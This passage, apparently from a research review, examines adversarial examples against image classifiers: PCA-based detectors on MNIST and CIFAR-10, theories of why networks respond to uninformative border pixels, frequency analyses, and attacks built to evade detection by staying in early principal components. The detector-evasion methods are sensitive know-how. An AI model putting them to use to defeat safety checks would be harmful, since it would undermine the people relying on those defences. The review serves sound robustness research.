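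An attack depends on the image because it follows the gradient at that image, but this dependence has little effect on the variance when νⱼ is much larger than λⱼ. The exact variance after the attack is λⱼ + νⱼ plus twice the covariance between the clean coefficient and the perturbation's coefficient. Along a constant direction, the clean coefficient never varies, so the covariance is zero for any attack. Along a low-variance component, the covariance can't exceed √(λⱼνⱼ) in size. If νⱼ is 10,000 times λⱼ, for example, the new variance must lie between 9,801 and 10,201 times the old one, compared with 10,001 times under independence.

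In *Attack-Agnostic Adversarial Detection*, Cheng, Hussein and colleagues (2022) use a version of this derivation to justify a detector based on late components. They assume that the perturbation is independent of the image and show that the variance along a component can rise by at most the squared L2 size of the perturbation. They conclude that adversarial images are easiest to distinguish along the components with the smallest variance. The derivation is sound under that assumption, but it applies equally to non-adversarial noise. The upper bound is also far above the increase that ordinary noise would produce. The increase reaches the bound only if the whole perturbation lies along one component, whereas noise spread evenly over the 3,072 components of CIFAR-10 adds only 1/3,072 of that amount to each.

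Their measurements on CIFAR-10 do show a difference between attacks and noise. They averaged the deviation along the last component over 1,000 images, for maximum pixel changes from 1/255 to 8/255. The average deviation came much closer to the upper bound under the fast gradient sign method than under Gaussian or uniform noise. So on photographs, this attack seems to put more of its perturbation into the last component than random noise does, and amplification alone can't explain that.

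## Theory of training: why attacks change pixels that carry no information

A changed border pixel stands out in MNIST because the border is normally blank, but this doesn't explain why an attack changes it. A pixel that is zero in every training image can't help a classifier tell a 3 from a 7. If the classifier ignored that pixel, the gradient at the pixel would be zero and the fast gradient sign method wouldn't change it. Attacks do change border pixels, so trained classifiers must respond to those pixels.

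### Tilting a boundary at no cost

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, showed that a linear classifier can respond to pixels that carry no information without losing accuracy. If the training images are points on a sheet of paper, with the 3s on the left and the 7s on the right, the classifier's boundary is a second sheet that cuts through the paper along a line between them. The second sheet can stand upright or lean until it almost lies on the paper. As long as it cuts the paper along the same line, it sorts every point the same way, but it passes much closer to the points when it leans.

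If a point is a distance D from the line, its distance from the boundary is D·cos θ, where θ is the boundary's lean from upright. That distance is 0.99D at 9 degrees and 0.16D at 81 degrees. The boundary at 81 degrees is about six times closer, and the shortest path to it is almost perpendicular to the paper.

If the images vary a little in the direction of the tilt, some labels change. For normally distributed data, Tanay and Griffin derive the share that changes as

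(1/π) · [arctan(r · tan θ₂) − arctan(r · tan θ₁)]

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the old and new lean, and r is the standard deviation along the direction of the tilt divided by the standard deviation across the boundary. If r is 1/1000, a tilt from 9 to 81 degrees changes only 0.2% of the labels.

Training won't necessarily tilt the boundary just because a tilt has little effect on accuracy. Tanay and Griffin attribute the tilt to overfitting. They trained linear support vector machines (SVMs), which look for the boundary with the widest gap between the classes, to tell 3s from 7s. They used seven strengths of regularisation, which penalises large weights. Under the strongest penalty, the weights nearly matched the difference between the average 3 and the average 7. Under the weakest, the weights pointed 83 degrees away from that difference and relied more on low-variance components, and the SVM made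 more errors on test images.

However, the weights never tilted along directions in which the images do not vary at all, because such a tilt would not improve the fit to any training image. An SVM's weight vector is a weighted sum of training images, so it is zero at every pixel where all of them are zero. An attacker who followed the SVM's gradient would leave those pixels unchanged. Overfitting can therefore explain a response to nearly constant pixels, but a response to strictly constant pixels needs another explanation.

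Preprocessing can make the problem much worse. When Tanay and Griffin divided each pixel by its standard deviation before training, the largest weights moved to the edge of the image. The test error was only 1.2%, yet changes to pixels away from the digit could flip its label. With PCA whitening, the test error was 1.5%, and a perturbation with an L2 norm of around 10⁻¹⁸ could flip the label, because whitening had magnified rounding error along directions without variance.

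### Weights that training never reaches

A neural network starts from random weights, and this makes a difference at constant pixels. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, analyse a network with d inputs and one hidden layer of m neurons:

N(x) = Σᵢ uᵢ · max(0, wᵢᵀx)

The list wᵢ holds the d weights that connect the pixels to neuron i. The neuron is active when wᵢᵀx is positive and outputs zero otherwise. The sign of N(x) gives the label. Each first-layer weight starts as a draw from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/d. Each output weight uᵢ is randomly set to +1/√m or −1/√m and stays fixed during training. The training images lie in a flat subspace of d − ℓ dimensions, so ℓ mutually perpendicular directions point out of it. If ℓ pixels are zero in every image, each of those pixels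 gives one of these directions.

The proof uses the fact that gradient descent only adds multiples of training images to wᵢ, since the derivative of N(x) with respect to wᵢ is uᵢx when neuron i is active and zero otherwise. Any such sum is zero at a pixel where all the images are zero, so the weights on that pixel keep their random starting values however long training lasts. The same argument works for a deeper network if its first layer has a separate weight for every pixel and training includes no regularisation.

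These weights have no effect on clean images, because the network multiplies them by zero, but they do affect the attacker's gradient. The derivative of N with respect to a constant pixel is the sum, over the active neurons, of uᵢ times the neuron's weight for that pixel. This is a sum of random numbers, so it is almost never exactly zero.

Suppose k of the m neurons are active for an image. Each term in the sum has variance 1/(md), so the derivative for one constant pixel has variance k/(md). Over ℓ such pixels, the squared length of the off-subspace gradient should be about kℓ/(md). Melamed and colleagues prove that its length is at least

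√(kℓ / (2md))

with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16) over the random starting weights. The factor of 2 allows for bad luck in the draw.

For MNIST, d is 784, and Carlini and Wagner found 74 components without variance. If half the neurons are active, the bound is √(0.5 × 74 / (2 × 784)), or about 0.15, and it holds with probability 0.99. A typical value would be 0.22.

The derivative at a typical constant pixel is about 0.02 in size, which is enough for an attack to alter the pixel but probably not enough to change many labels. If an attacker could move all 74 pixels by 0.25 in the most harmful direction, the output would change by about 0.37. But a blank pixel can only get brighter, so about half of them would stay at zero and the change would be nearer 0.19. If N(x) is 3 for the clean image, the attack needs a change of 3, and the border supplies about 6% of it. This is a rough calculation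 for a small idealised network, but it suggests that border changes can be very easy to detect even when they have almost no effect on the label.

Melamed and colleagues also prove a stronger theorem, in which a small off-subspace perturbation flips the label. The same direction works for every image in the subspace, and only the distance and sign depend on the image. The theorem requires ℓ to be at least 32(m − 1) · log(m²d), which they call a limitation of their proof technique. With 784 pixels, no network with four or more hidden neurons can meet this condition, and with ℓ = 74, no network with two or more can. For MNIST, the theory therefore guarantees a gradient in the border pixels, but not that changing those pixels will flip the label.

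### Smaller starting weights and regularisation

If leftover random weights cause the vulnerability, shrinking them should reduce it. Melamed and colleagues show that when the starting weights have standard deviation β, the off-subspace gradient has length at most β√(2kℓ/m) with high probability. Replacing the usual β = 1/√d with β = 1/(d√2) makes the gradient about 40 times smaller when d is 784.

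L2 regularisation adds ½λ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. With a step size of η, each training step multiplies an off-subspace weight by 1 − ηλ, because nothing else acts on it. After T steps, both the weight and the bound on the gradient have shrunk by the factor

(1 − ηλ)^T

If ηλ is 0.0001, for example, 10,000 steps leave 37% of the starting weight and 50,000 steps leave 0.7%.

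They tested the first remedy on MNIST digits projected onto the first 32 principal components. They divided the starting weights in the first layer of a three-layer network by various factors, trained the network, and used projected gradient descent to measure how far 200 random points lay from the decision boundary. Smaller starting weights increased this distance for unrestricted attacks and for attacks confined to off-subspace directions, but had almost no effect on it for attacks confined to the data subspace.

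This is good evidence for the mechanism, because only the starting weights differed between the networks. It is weaker evidence of how much the mechanism matters for ordinary MNIST, because the projection creates 752 off-subspace directions, about ten times as many as in the original digits, and raises the bound on the gradient from 0.15 to 0.49. Many of the new directions involve pixels in the middle of the image, where the strokes are.

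### What happens at full convergence

Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, object that the effect depends on stopping training early. They rely on an earlier theorem about networks that keep training after they classify every training image correctly. The weights grow without bound, but their proportions settle, and in the limit each neuron's weights are a weighted sum of training images, as in an SVM. In Melamed and colleagues' setting, such a sum has no off-subspace part. The off-subspace part of the weights stays at its initial value while the rest grows, so its share of the total falls to zero.

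The objection is correct about the limit, but real training may never get close to it. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, study a network of two neurons with two training points. They prove that gradient descent reaches the most robust boundary, but that for almost all starting weights the remaining distance shrinks only as 1/ln(t), where t is the number of steps. Halving that distance requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. Their inputs are single numbers, so the example has no off-subspace directions, but it does show that the weights grow slowly, in proportion to ln(t). If weights in larger networks grow at a similar rate, the leftover starting weights will matter for any practical length of training. Haldar and colleagues accept that starting weights are still a factor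 in practice, but deny that they are the main cause.

Their own theory concerns the gap between the number of pixels, D, and the much smaller number of dimensions along which real images vary, d. Estimates of d for MNIST range from 13 to 38, depending on the method. In their model, the images form clusters, and all images in a cluster share a small random offset spread across all D dimensions. Training does adjust the weights that respond to the offset, and these weights act as extra bias terms. Informally, their theorem is that as D − d grows, a fully trained two-layer network still classifies clean images correctly, but the off-subspace perturbation needed to fool it changes each pixel less. The largest change to any pixel tends to zero, while the perturbation's L2 size levels off.

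In Haldar and colleagues' model, every image in a cluster has the same offset and the same label, so the offset helps to predict the label, even though they present the model as an account of useless dimensions. The perturbation in their proof moves an image from the offsets of one label towards those of the other. A blank corner of MNIST is the same for all ten digits, so it has no offset that differs by label. The theorem therefore fits faint but informative patterns better than constant pixels.

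In experiments closer to the case of the MNIST border, they added a frame of constant grey pixels to each digit. The frame adds no information and leaves the distances between images unchanged. A convolutional network trained on the framed digits was easier to fool, and wider frames increased the effect until it levelled off. The same happened with Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of clothing pictures in the MNIST format. These results show that uninformative pixels can make a network more vulnerable, but not how much of the perturbation falls on the frame. Grey pixels also differ from the black ones in the MNIST border, because the grey value of 0.5 lets training change the weights attached to them. In separate simulations, using weight decay or starting with weights 100 times smaller made the networks only slightly more robust.

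Haldar and colleagues also trained networks to tell dogs from churches in ImageNet pictures at three resolutions, and the networks were more vulnerable at higher resolution. Tanay and Griffin had found no such effect with a linear SVM when they enlarged MNIST digits from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels. The perturbation needed to fool the SVM stayed about the same size per pixel. The results may differ because an SVM has no leftover random weights, but the two studies also used different pictures and attacks.

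### Pixels that vary a little

Most border pixels contain ink in a few images, so training does change their weights. *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* (Haldar, Xing and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up paper, argues that it changes them very slowly. Gradient descent has to take steps small enough for the high-variance directions, and steps that small make little progress along the low-variance ones. For logistic regression and a two-layer linear network, the number of steps needed along a low-variance direction grows with the ratio of the high variance to the low one. A central pixel might have a variance of 0.1. A border pixel that equals 0.1 in one image out of 60,000 and zero in the rest has a variance about 600,000 times smaller, so in practice its weight will also stay near its random initial value.

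The paper's experiments are less convincing. After 1,000 passes through MNIST with an optimiser that corrects for differences in variance, an ordinary network resisted about 80% of attacks at ε = 0.3, whereas Mądry and colleagues had reported 3.5% for ordinary training. On CIFAR-10, 4,000 passes with a standard optimiser gave about 60% at ε = 8/255, against 47% for a network trained on adversarial images. Networks with batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales the signals inside a network, did not improve. It would be surprising if ordinary training beat training on adversarial images. Very long training brings the loss so close to zero that its gradient can be rounded to zero, and projected gradient descent would then fail for numerical reasons. An attack on the network's raw scores would be a better test.

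### From small gradients to visible changes

The theory does not cover the design of the MNIST classifier or the rule by which the attack turns a gradient into a change to the image. Melamed and colleagues list convolutional networks and the L-infinity distance among their open questions.

A convolutional network slides the same small filters over the whole image, so no first-layer weight belongs to a border pixel alone, and training on strokes in the middle also changes how the network responds to ink in a corner. But leftover randomness can survive in a later layer, which in many such networks has a separate weight for each position. A given filter always produces the same output at blank positions, so training either leaves the weights on those outputs unchanged or changes them all by the same amount, and the random differences between them remain. This follows from the same algebra as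 Melamed and colleagues' proof, but their theorem doesn't cover it.

The size of the trace depends even more on the attack's rule. The fast gradient sign method ignores the size of a derivative, so it still changes the border by the full ε when smaller starting weights or L2 regularisation make the border less useful to an attacker. It also does so after very long training, because the leftover weights lose importance but do not reach zero.

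The Carlini-Wagner attack changes pixels roughly in proportion to their influence. Suppose the whole gradient has length 2 and the perturbation has an L2 size of 2.05. A constant pixel with a derivative of 0.025 would then change by about 0.026, which is between six and seven grey levels. If the starting weights were 40 times smaller, the pixel would change by less than a fifth of a level, and rounding would remove the change.

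Training can also remove the border gradient altogether. Mądry and colleagues inspected an MNIST network that they had trained on adversarial images. It used only three of the 32 filters in its first layer, and each had a single non-zero weight, so the layer just rescaled the image and set values below a threshold to zero. Small changes to dark pixels therefore had no effect on the output. The gradient at those pixels should be exactly zero, so the fast gradient sign method should leave a blank border blank. Projected gradient descent would still brighten the border if it began from a random start.

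Recent work also suggests that much of a typical perturbation contributes little to fooling the classifier. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) calculates a small subspace from a network's trained weights. Removing that subspace from the perturbations cut the attack's success rate from 28.01% to 9.20%, while removing a random subspace of the same dimension cut it only to 25.42%. The experiment did not test constant pixels separately. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) treats off-subspace vulnerability as one of several competing explanations of adversarial images.

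The border trace on MNIST thus arises because the dataset has pixels that never vary, ordinary training leaves the network with an arbitrary response to them, and the attack turns that response into a change large enough to detect. With an SVM, or a network that uses Mądry and colleagues' thresholds, the same sign step on the same digits should leave no trace at these pixels, although both classifiers can still be fooled.

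## Changing the dataset: does the gap survive on photographs?

If blank borders cause the gap on MNIST, it should shrink or disappear on images without them, such as the photographs in CIFAR-10. Melamed and colleagues find that 90% of the variance lies in a similar number of components in each dataset, the first 98 in CIFAR-10 and the first 86 in MNIST. But MNIST also has dozens of components with no variance, whereas the variance in CIFAR-10 seems to tail off smoothly. According to *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026), the variance of component j in CIFAR-10 falls almost exactly in proportion to j^(−1.35) between ranks 11 and 200, a gradual fifty-fold drop.

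Late components of photographs can also carry information about the label, unlike the blank corners of MNIST digits. *Many Perception Tasks are Highly Redundant Functions of their Input Data* (2024) projects CIFAR-10 images onto bands of components and trains networks on each band. People can't perceive the late bands, but networks trained on them still reach what the paper calls non-trivial accuracy.

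### Carlini and Wagner's repeat on CIFAR-10

Carlini and Wagner repeated their component-score test on CIFAR-10 and found no detectable difference between clean and adversarial images. They concluded that the 2016 detector is specific to MNIST. But Hendrycks and Gimpel had reported an AUROC of 92.8% on CIFAR-10 for their iterative attack, and 100% for the fast gradient sign method. Each result may be right for the images it was based on, but they cannot both hold for CIFAR-10 in general.

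The two teams used different statistics. The 2016 detector whitens the last 572 coefficients of a single image and takes their variance. Carlini and Wagner describe only the score S(j), the mean absolute coefficient along one component, and do not say that they ran the 2016 detector on CIFAR-10.

The attacks also had different goals. Carlini and Wagner looked for the smallest change that would make the classifier mislabel an image. Hendrycks and Gimpel kept an adversarial image only if the classifier gave a randomly chosen wrong label a probability above 50%, which generally takes a larger change.

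The size of the perturbation probably matters most. A step of 10/255 on all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image has an L2 size of (10/255) × √3072, or about 2.2. Carlini and Wagner report a mean of 0.169 for their attack on an undefended CIFAR-10 network, about a thirteenth as large. Hendrycks and Gimpel give 0.43 for an iterative attack with the same settings as the one in their detection test.

We can estimate how much these perturbation sizes should raise the 2016 score. The fast gradient sign method raised the mean score by about 71. If every attack puts the same share of its perturbation into the late components, the rise is proportional to the square of the perturbation's L2 size.

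| Attack on CIFAR-10 | L2 size | Typical change per value, in grey levels | Estimated rise in score | Rise in clean standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign, 10/255 | 2.2 | 10 | 71 (measured) | 34 |
| Iterative, Hendrycks and Gimpel | 0.43 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| Carlini-Wagner L2 | 0.169 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

We also need the shape of the clean distribution to convert a rise in score into an AUROC. Scores cannot be negative, and their standard deviation of 2.05 exceeds their mean of 1.46, so most clean images must score low while a few score very high. A log-normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation is a reasonable guess. Adding 2.8 to every score then gives an AUROC of 92%, close to the 92.8% that Hendrycks and Gimpel measured. Adding 0.4 gives about 66%, too low for a good detector. By this estimate, perturbation size alone accounts for most of the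 disagreement.

Detection on photographs is limited by how much clean images differ in fine detail. If the 572 whitened coefficients of every clean image were independent and normal with variance 1, the scores would have a standard deviation of √(2/572), or 0.06, and even a rise of 0.4 would be easy to spot. The actual standard deviation is about 35 times larger because of these differences. A plane in a clear sky has very little fine detail and a furry animal has a lot, so a slightly altered plane can still score lower than an unaltered cat.

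A rise of 0.4 in the score corresponds to an increase of about 20% in S(j) on the late components. With 10,000 test images, the sampling error of S(j) should be around 1%, so an average over the whole test set should reveal the increase even though single images would not. It is unclear why Carlini and Wagner do not report such an increase for CIFAR-10. They give neither a number nor a plot, but if they judged by eye from a plot that covers several orders of magnitude, they could easily have missed it.

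Their attack may also put a smaller share of its perturbation into the late components than the fast gradient sign method does. Taking the sign of a gradient turns smooth variation into abrupt jumps between +ε and −ε, which adds fine detail that the gradient lacks. Computing both statistics on the same adversarial images would settle the question, but neither team reports doing so.

Carlini and Wagner's comparison of the two datasets has a related weakness, because their perturbations were much larger on MNIST. The mean there was 2.05 over 784 pixels, or about 19 grey levels per pixel, compared with 0.8 on CIFAR-10. The smaller perturbation, as well as the missing border, could therefore explain why CIFAR-10 shows no gap. Their evidence on MNIST alone supports the border explanation better, since most of the gap is in the 74 components without variance.

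### Other detectors on both datasets

Carlini and Wagner tested several other detectors on both datasets. One uses kernel density estimation, which measures how closely an image resembles the training images that share its assigned label. Let h(x) be the output of the network's last hidden layer for image x, and let X be the set of training images with the label that the network gives x. The score is

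KDE(x) = (1/|X|) · Σ exp(−‖h(x) − h(s)‖² / σ²)

where the sum runs over the images s in X, and σ controls how quickly similarity fades with distance. The detector flags images with low scores, on the theory that an adversarial image lands in an unusual place for its new label.

This rule worked on MNIST when the attacker ignored the detector. On CIFAR-10, the adversarial image scored higher than its original 80% of the time, so the network placed it closer to typical members of the wrong class than it had placed the original to typical members of the right class. Reversing the rule would help against this attack, but a gap that changes direction with the dataset is unlikely to be a general property of adversarial images.

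The detector works on the last hidden layer, not on pixels, so border pixels do not obviously explain this reversal, and the two datasets evidently differ in more than their borders. Carlini and Wagner suggest that the method amounts to a nearest-neighbour classifier, which is known to resist attacks on MNIST.

They also tried the maximum mean discrepancy test, which compares two whole sets of images. It computes the average similarity within each set and subtracts the average similarity between the sets. To check whether the difference could be due to chance, the test repeatedly shuffles the images into two new sets and counts how often these differ more than the real ones. They found no significant difference with 100 MNIST images or with 10,000 CIFAR-10 images.

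Carlini and Wagner regard this as one of the most powerful tests available and infer that statistical tests will not detect adversarial images unless the tests are significantly modified. Their own MNIST results are evidence against that inference, since the component scores showed an obvious gap under the same attack. A general measure of similarity can easily miss a change in a few unusual pixels. The squared distance between two random MNIST digits averages about 106, twice the total variance of 53, and a perturbation of size 2.05 adds only about 4. For the same reason, the CIFAR-10 result is weak evidence about whether there is a gap confined to late components.

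The table adds two more of their detectors, again tested against an attacker who ignores them. One is a network trained to recognise adversarial images. The other randomly switches off parts of the classifier and checks whether its output is stable.

| Detector | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Component scores | clear gap | no detectable difference |
| Kernel density | detects the attack | adversarial image scores as more typical 80% of the time |
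| Maximum mean discrepancy | no detection with 100 images | no detection with 10,000 images |
| Trained network | about 98% detected | 70% detected, with 40% false positives |
| Random switching-off | 75% detected | 95% detected |

The last detector did better on CIFAR-10, so MNIST is not the easier dataset for every method. Carlini and Wagner's advice to test on more than MNIST still applies.

### The case for a real gap on photographs

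The best evidence that late components reveal attacks on photographs comes from Cheng and colleagues. Their detector combines two features. The least-significant-component feature consists of an image's unwhitened coefficients along the last 32 principal components. The Hessian feature consists of 13 numbers that measure how sharply the classifier's loss curves around the image, at the input and at inner layers. Cheng and colleagues fit a probability density to these 45 numbers on clean images only, and flag images that have low density under this fit.

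They tested it on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). The table gives the AUROC for each of eight attacks, with the fast gradient sign method and its two iterative versions in one row.

| Attack | Limit on the change | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign and two iterative versions | 8/255 per value | 99.9–100% | 99.8–100% | 100% |
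| Carlini-Wagner | L2 budget of 1 | 94.3% | 81.6% | 97.9% |
| DeepFool (seeks a minimal L2 change) | L2 budget of 1 | 84.6% | 73.3% | 91.7% |
| SparseFool | few pixels | 98.6% | 90.1% | 99.4% |
| One-pixel attack | one pixel | 82.5% | 82.0% | 94.6% |
| AutoAttack (a combination of attacks) | 0.3 per value | 98.9% | 90.8% | 99.4% |

The overall figures are 94.9%, 89.7% and 94.6%. The last seems to be a slip, since the eight SVHN results average 97.9%.

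Some of these attacks are easy to detect because they allow large perturbations. AutoAttack's limit of 0.3 lets every pixel value change by 76 grey levels, which anyone could see. The limit of 8/255 allows a perturbation with an L2 size of 1.7, ten times the mean size that Carlini and Wagner needed on CIFAR-10. Even the budget of 1 for the Carlini-Wagner attack is six times that mean, so the AUROC of 94.3% does not directly contradict Carlini and Wagner's null result.

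But the late components also contribute. Without the Hessian feature, the average AUROC on CIFAR-10 over the eight attacks is still 88.5%. Even if the late components detected SparseFool, AutoAttack and the three sign attacks perfectly, the other three attacks (DeepFool, one-pixel and Carlini-Wagner) would have to average at least 69%, because no AUROC can exceed 100%. A density fitted to the first 32 components instead gives 50.0%, which is chance. This is good evidence that the gap also lies late in the ranking on photographs, where a blank border cannot explain it.

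The trace seems faint when the attacker looks for the smallest change. When Cheng and colleagues made adversarial images with a different network from the one the detector protects, the AUROC for DeepFool on CIFAR-10 fell from 84.6% to 59.0%. The late components depend only on the image, whereas the Hessian feature depends on the protected network, so most of the detector's earlier success against DeepFool probably came from the Hessian feature. However, the AUROC for the Carlini-Wagner attack was still 88.3%, and the perturbations may also have differed between the two networks.

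Other studies report similar gaps, but they measure different things. In *Principal Component Properties of Adversarial Samples*, Jere, Herbig and colleagues (2020) treat the rows of a single ImageNet picture as the data for PCA. They rebuild the picture one component at a time and record how many components it takes before the classifier's label stops changing, and the classifier's confidence at that point. A detector trained on these two numbers caught an average of 93.36% of adversarial images in tests on other combinations of attack and network, including the Carlini-Wagner attack. The samples were small, with 100 adversarial images per combination and 128 clean ones. The method also measures how stable a label is when detail is removed, so it could work even if adversarial images had entirely normal late coefficients.

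*Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) applies PCA to the final features of a CIFAR-10 network instead of to pixels. Images altered by the fast gradient sign method vary more than clean ones along the low-variance components, which contribute almost nothing to classification. The first nine components alone give 94.1% accuracy, the same as all 512, while the remaining 503 give 20.5%. Unaltered photographs of house numbers from SVHN also vary more along the low-variance components than CIFAR-10 images do. A large value on these components may therefore show only that an image is unlike the training set, not that someone attacked it.

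*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* (2021) offers a geometric version of the claim. The paper approximates the surface on which natural images lie, using a neural network that compresses images heavily, and finds that adversarial perturbations are roughly perpendicular to it on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The result survives the change of dataset, but it is weak evidence about attacks without a comparison with random perturbations, which would also be nearly perpendicular to a surface with far fewer dimensions than the image space. If the surface had 98 dimensions out of 3,072, only √(98/3072), or 18%, of a random perturbation's length would lie along it, and the perturbation would be about 80 degrees from the surface.

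Some later work assumes the gap exists. *Efficient detection of adversarial images* (Yadav, Mundra and colleagues, 2020) starts from the claim that adversarial noise lies mainly in the least significant components. Its detector adds random noise to those components of CIFAR-10 images and flags an image if its label changes. The detector may work because adversarial images often lie close to a decision boundary, so its success would not confirm that the adversarial noise lies mainly in those components.

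### Are perturbations high-frequency?

The idea that attacks favour late principal components resembles the common belief that adversarial perturbations are high-frequency noise. Spatial frequency is the rate at which brightness alternates across an image, so a gradual change from light to dark has a low frequency and a fine checkerboard has a high one. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be alike, so photographs contain little high-frequency variation, and their late principal components are mostly fine patterns.

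Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, found that whether this belief holds depends on the dataset. They used the discrete cosine transform, which rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns, to find which frequencies in a perturbation most affect a classifier's output. These were high frequencies on CIFAR-10, but low to middle frequencies on ImageNet and Tiny-ImageNet.

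They then restricted attacks to one frequency at a time. High-frequency attacks were more successful against an ordinary classifier on CIFAR-10, but not on Tiny-ImageNet or ImageNet. They also trained classifiers on images after removing 90% of the lowest quarter of frequencies. Accuracy fell by about 2% on CIFAR-10, 10% on Tiny-ImageNet and 35% on ImageNet. So classifiers trained on different datasets need different frequencies, and the attacks differ in a similar way.

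Image size is an obvious alternative explanation. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) argued in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations* that CIFAR-10 images are too small to contain a diverse range of frequencies. Maiya and colleagues shrank ImageNet and Tiny-ImageNet pictures, retrained their models and still saw the same behaviour. It also persisted with a second network design and an L2 attack. That makes the content of the pictures a better explanation than their size. Maiya and colleagues point out that their L-infinity results are harder to interpret than the L2 ones, because taking the sign of a low-frequency gradient introduces high frequencies.

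The frequencies of adversarial perturbations depend on the classifier as well as the dataset. In *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained one network on ordinary images, one on images with the high frequencies filtered out, and one on adversarial images, for each of several datasets. They attacked all three with projected gradient descent at ε = 8/255 and averaged the frequencies of the perturbations over 2,000 test images. The perturbations against the networks trained on filtered or adversarial images lay at lower frequencies than those against the network trained on ordinary images.

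On CIFAR-10, the network trained on filtered images classified 92.03% of clean images correctly but only 0.05% of adversarial ones. Training on filtered images moved the perturbations to lower frequencies but left the network almost completely vulnerable, so an attack does not need high frequencies to succeed. Huang and colleagues also found that the high-frequency part of a perturbation did more damage than the low-frequency part on CIFAR-10, but less on CIFAR-100. Both datasets have images of the same size, which is further evidence that size is not the explanation.

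Recent tests mostly indicate that no single band of frequencies is responsible. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) attacks models that answer questions about images. Its attacks succeeded 79% of the time when restricted to low frequencies and 82% when restricted to high frequencies. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) again found, in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, that CIFAR-10 perturbations against an ordinary classifier contain more high frequencies than those against a classifier trained on adversarial images.

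*Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) filters clean and adversarial images so that only frequencies below a cutoff remain. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, the difference in accuracy between the two sets grows as the cutoff rises. This is weak contrary evidence, because it would probably happen whichever frequencies the perturbation occupied. When the filter removes nearly everything, the classifier does badly on both sets, so their accuracies can't differ much. A higher cutoff improves accuracy on clean images and also lets through more of the perturbation.

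Much of the confusion comes from conflating where most of a perturbation lies with where it is easiest to notice. Clean photographs vary so little at high frequencies that an attack can put most of its perturbation into low frequencies and still be easiest to notice at high ones.

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Novel Perspective on Adversarial Examples Driven by Frequency*, run into this problem. They split images into frequency bands and compute the cosine similarity between the clean and adversarial versions of each band. The similarity is lowest in certain high-frequency bands, so they conclude that the perturbation is concentrated there. But a perturbation of the same size lowers the similarity more in a band where the clean image is faint. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) measures the perturbation itself and finds that the first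 principal components contribute very little to it, while the middle ones individually contribute the most.

The same distinction resolves an apparent conflict over Tiny-ImageNet. Maiya and colleagues found that attacks there work mainly through low to middle frequencies, yet Hendrycks and Gimpel detected attacks on the same dataset from its last 2,288 principal components. Both can be right if a small part of the perturbation lies in fine patterns that clean photographs barely contain. The detector would then be responding to a part that may do little to change the label and that an attacker might be able to leave out.

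## Changing the attack while the dataset stays fixed

If a trace is intrinsic to adversarial images, every successful attack must leave it. We can test this by keeping the images, classifier and detector the same and changing only the attack. If the new attack succeeds without leaving the trace, the trace was an attack artefact, meaning that it came from the original attack's procedure or settings.

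### A search that found almost nothing

Hendrycks and Gimpel ran a test of this kind on their own detector. They repeated their iterative attack but required the variance of the late coefficients to stay within one standard deviation of the mean for clean images. They enforced this by adding a penalty to the attack's loss that grows without limit as the variance nears either edge of the allowed range. The attack produced no adversarial images on MNIST and failed for 92% of the images on CIFAR-10. They concluded that these attacks have difficulty producing images with typical variance.

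The failure on MNIST may have more to do with the search than with the digits. By the earlier estimate, the standard deviation of the clean scores is about 0.01, so the band is extremely narrow. A constant pixel could then change by only about a thousandth of a grey level before the score left the band, but the attack's step size was a whole grey level. The penalty is a logarithm of the distance to the band's edge, so it is undefined outside the band and can't direct a search that overshoots back inside. The search could therefore fail even if many suitable digits existed.

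On CIFAR-10, the requirement was stricter than a practical detector would be. The upper edge of the band was a score of about 3.5, which about 9% of unaltered photographs exceed if clean scores follow the log-normal distribution assumed in the previous section. A detector allowed to flag only 1% of clean images would need a threshold of nearly 10. The search succeeded for the remaining 8% of images, so some adversarial photographs have ordinary scores.

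Another experiment in the same paper suggests that such searches can miss adversarial images that exist. Hendrycks and Gimpel's second detector measures how far the classifier's output probabilities are from uniform, and they constrained an attack to keep this measure close to its average on clean images. The search succeeded for 63% of images when the limit was half a standard deviation, and for 70% when it was a quarter. Any adversarial image that meets the tighter limit also meets the looser one, so unless the two runs used different starting images, the search with the looser limit must have missed some.

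### Attacks confined to the early components

Carlini and Wagner restricted the attack so that it could change only the first k principal components of an image. They still found adversarial images, and the 2016 detector did not catch them.

The algebra explains why the detector has nothing to work with. The components are perpendicular to each other, so a perturbation δ built from the first k has a coefficient of zero along every later one:

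uⱼᵀδ = 0 for all j > k

If k is at most 700 on MNIST, the attack doesn't change the 84 coefficients that the detector scores. Each adversarial digit therefore gets the same score as its clean original, so no threshold can separate the two. The constant pixels also stay at zero, because their directions are all among the last components.

This success is much stronger evidence than the earlier failure. A single adversarial image with normal late components refutes the claim that every adversarial image has abnormal ones. A failed search only shows that one program, with a particular loss function, step size and number of steps, didn't find such an image.

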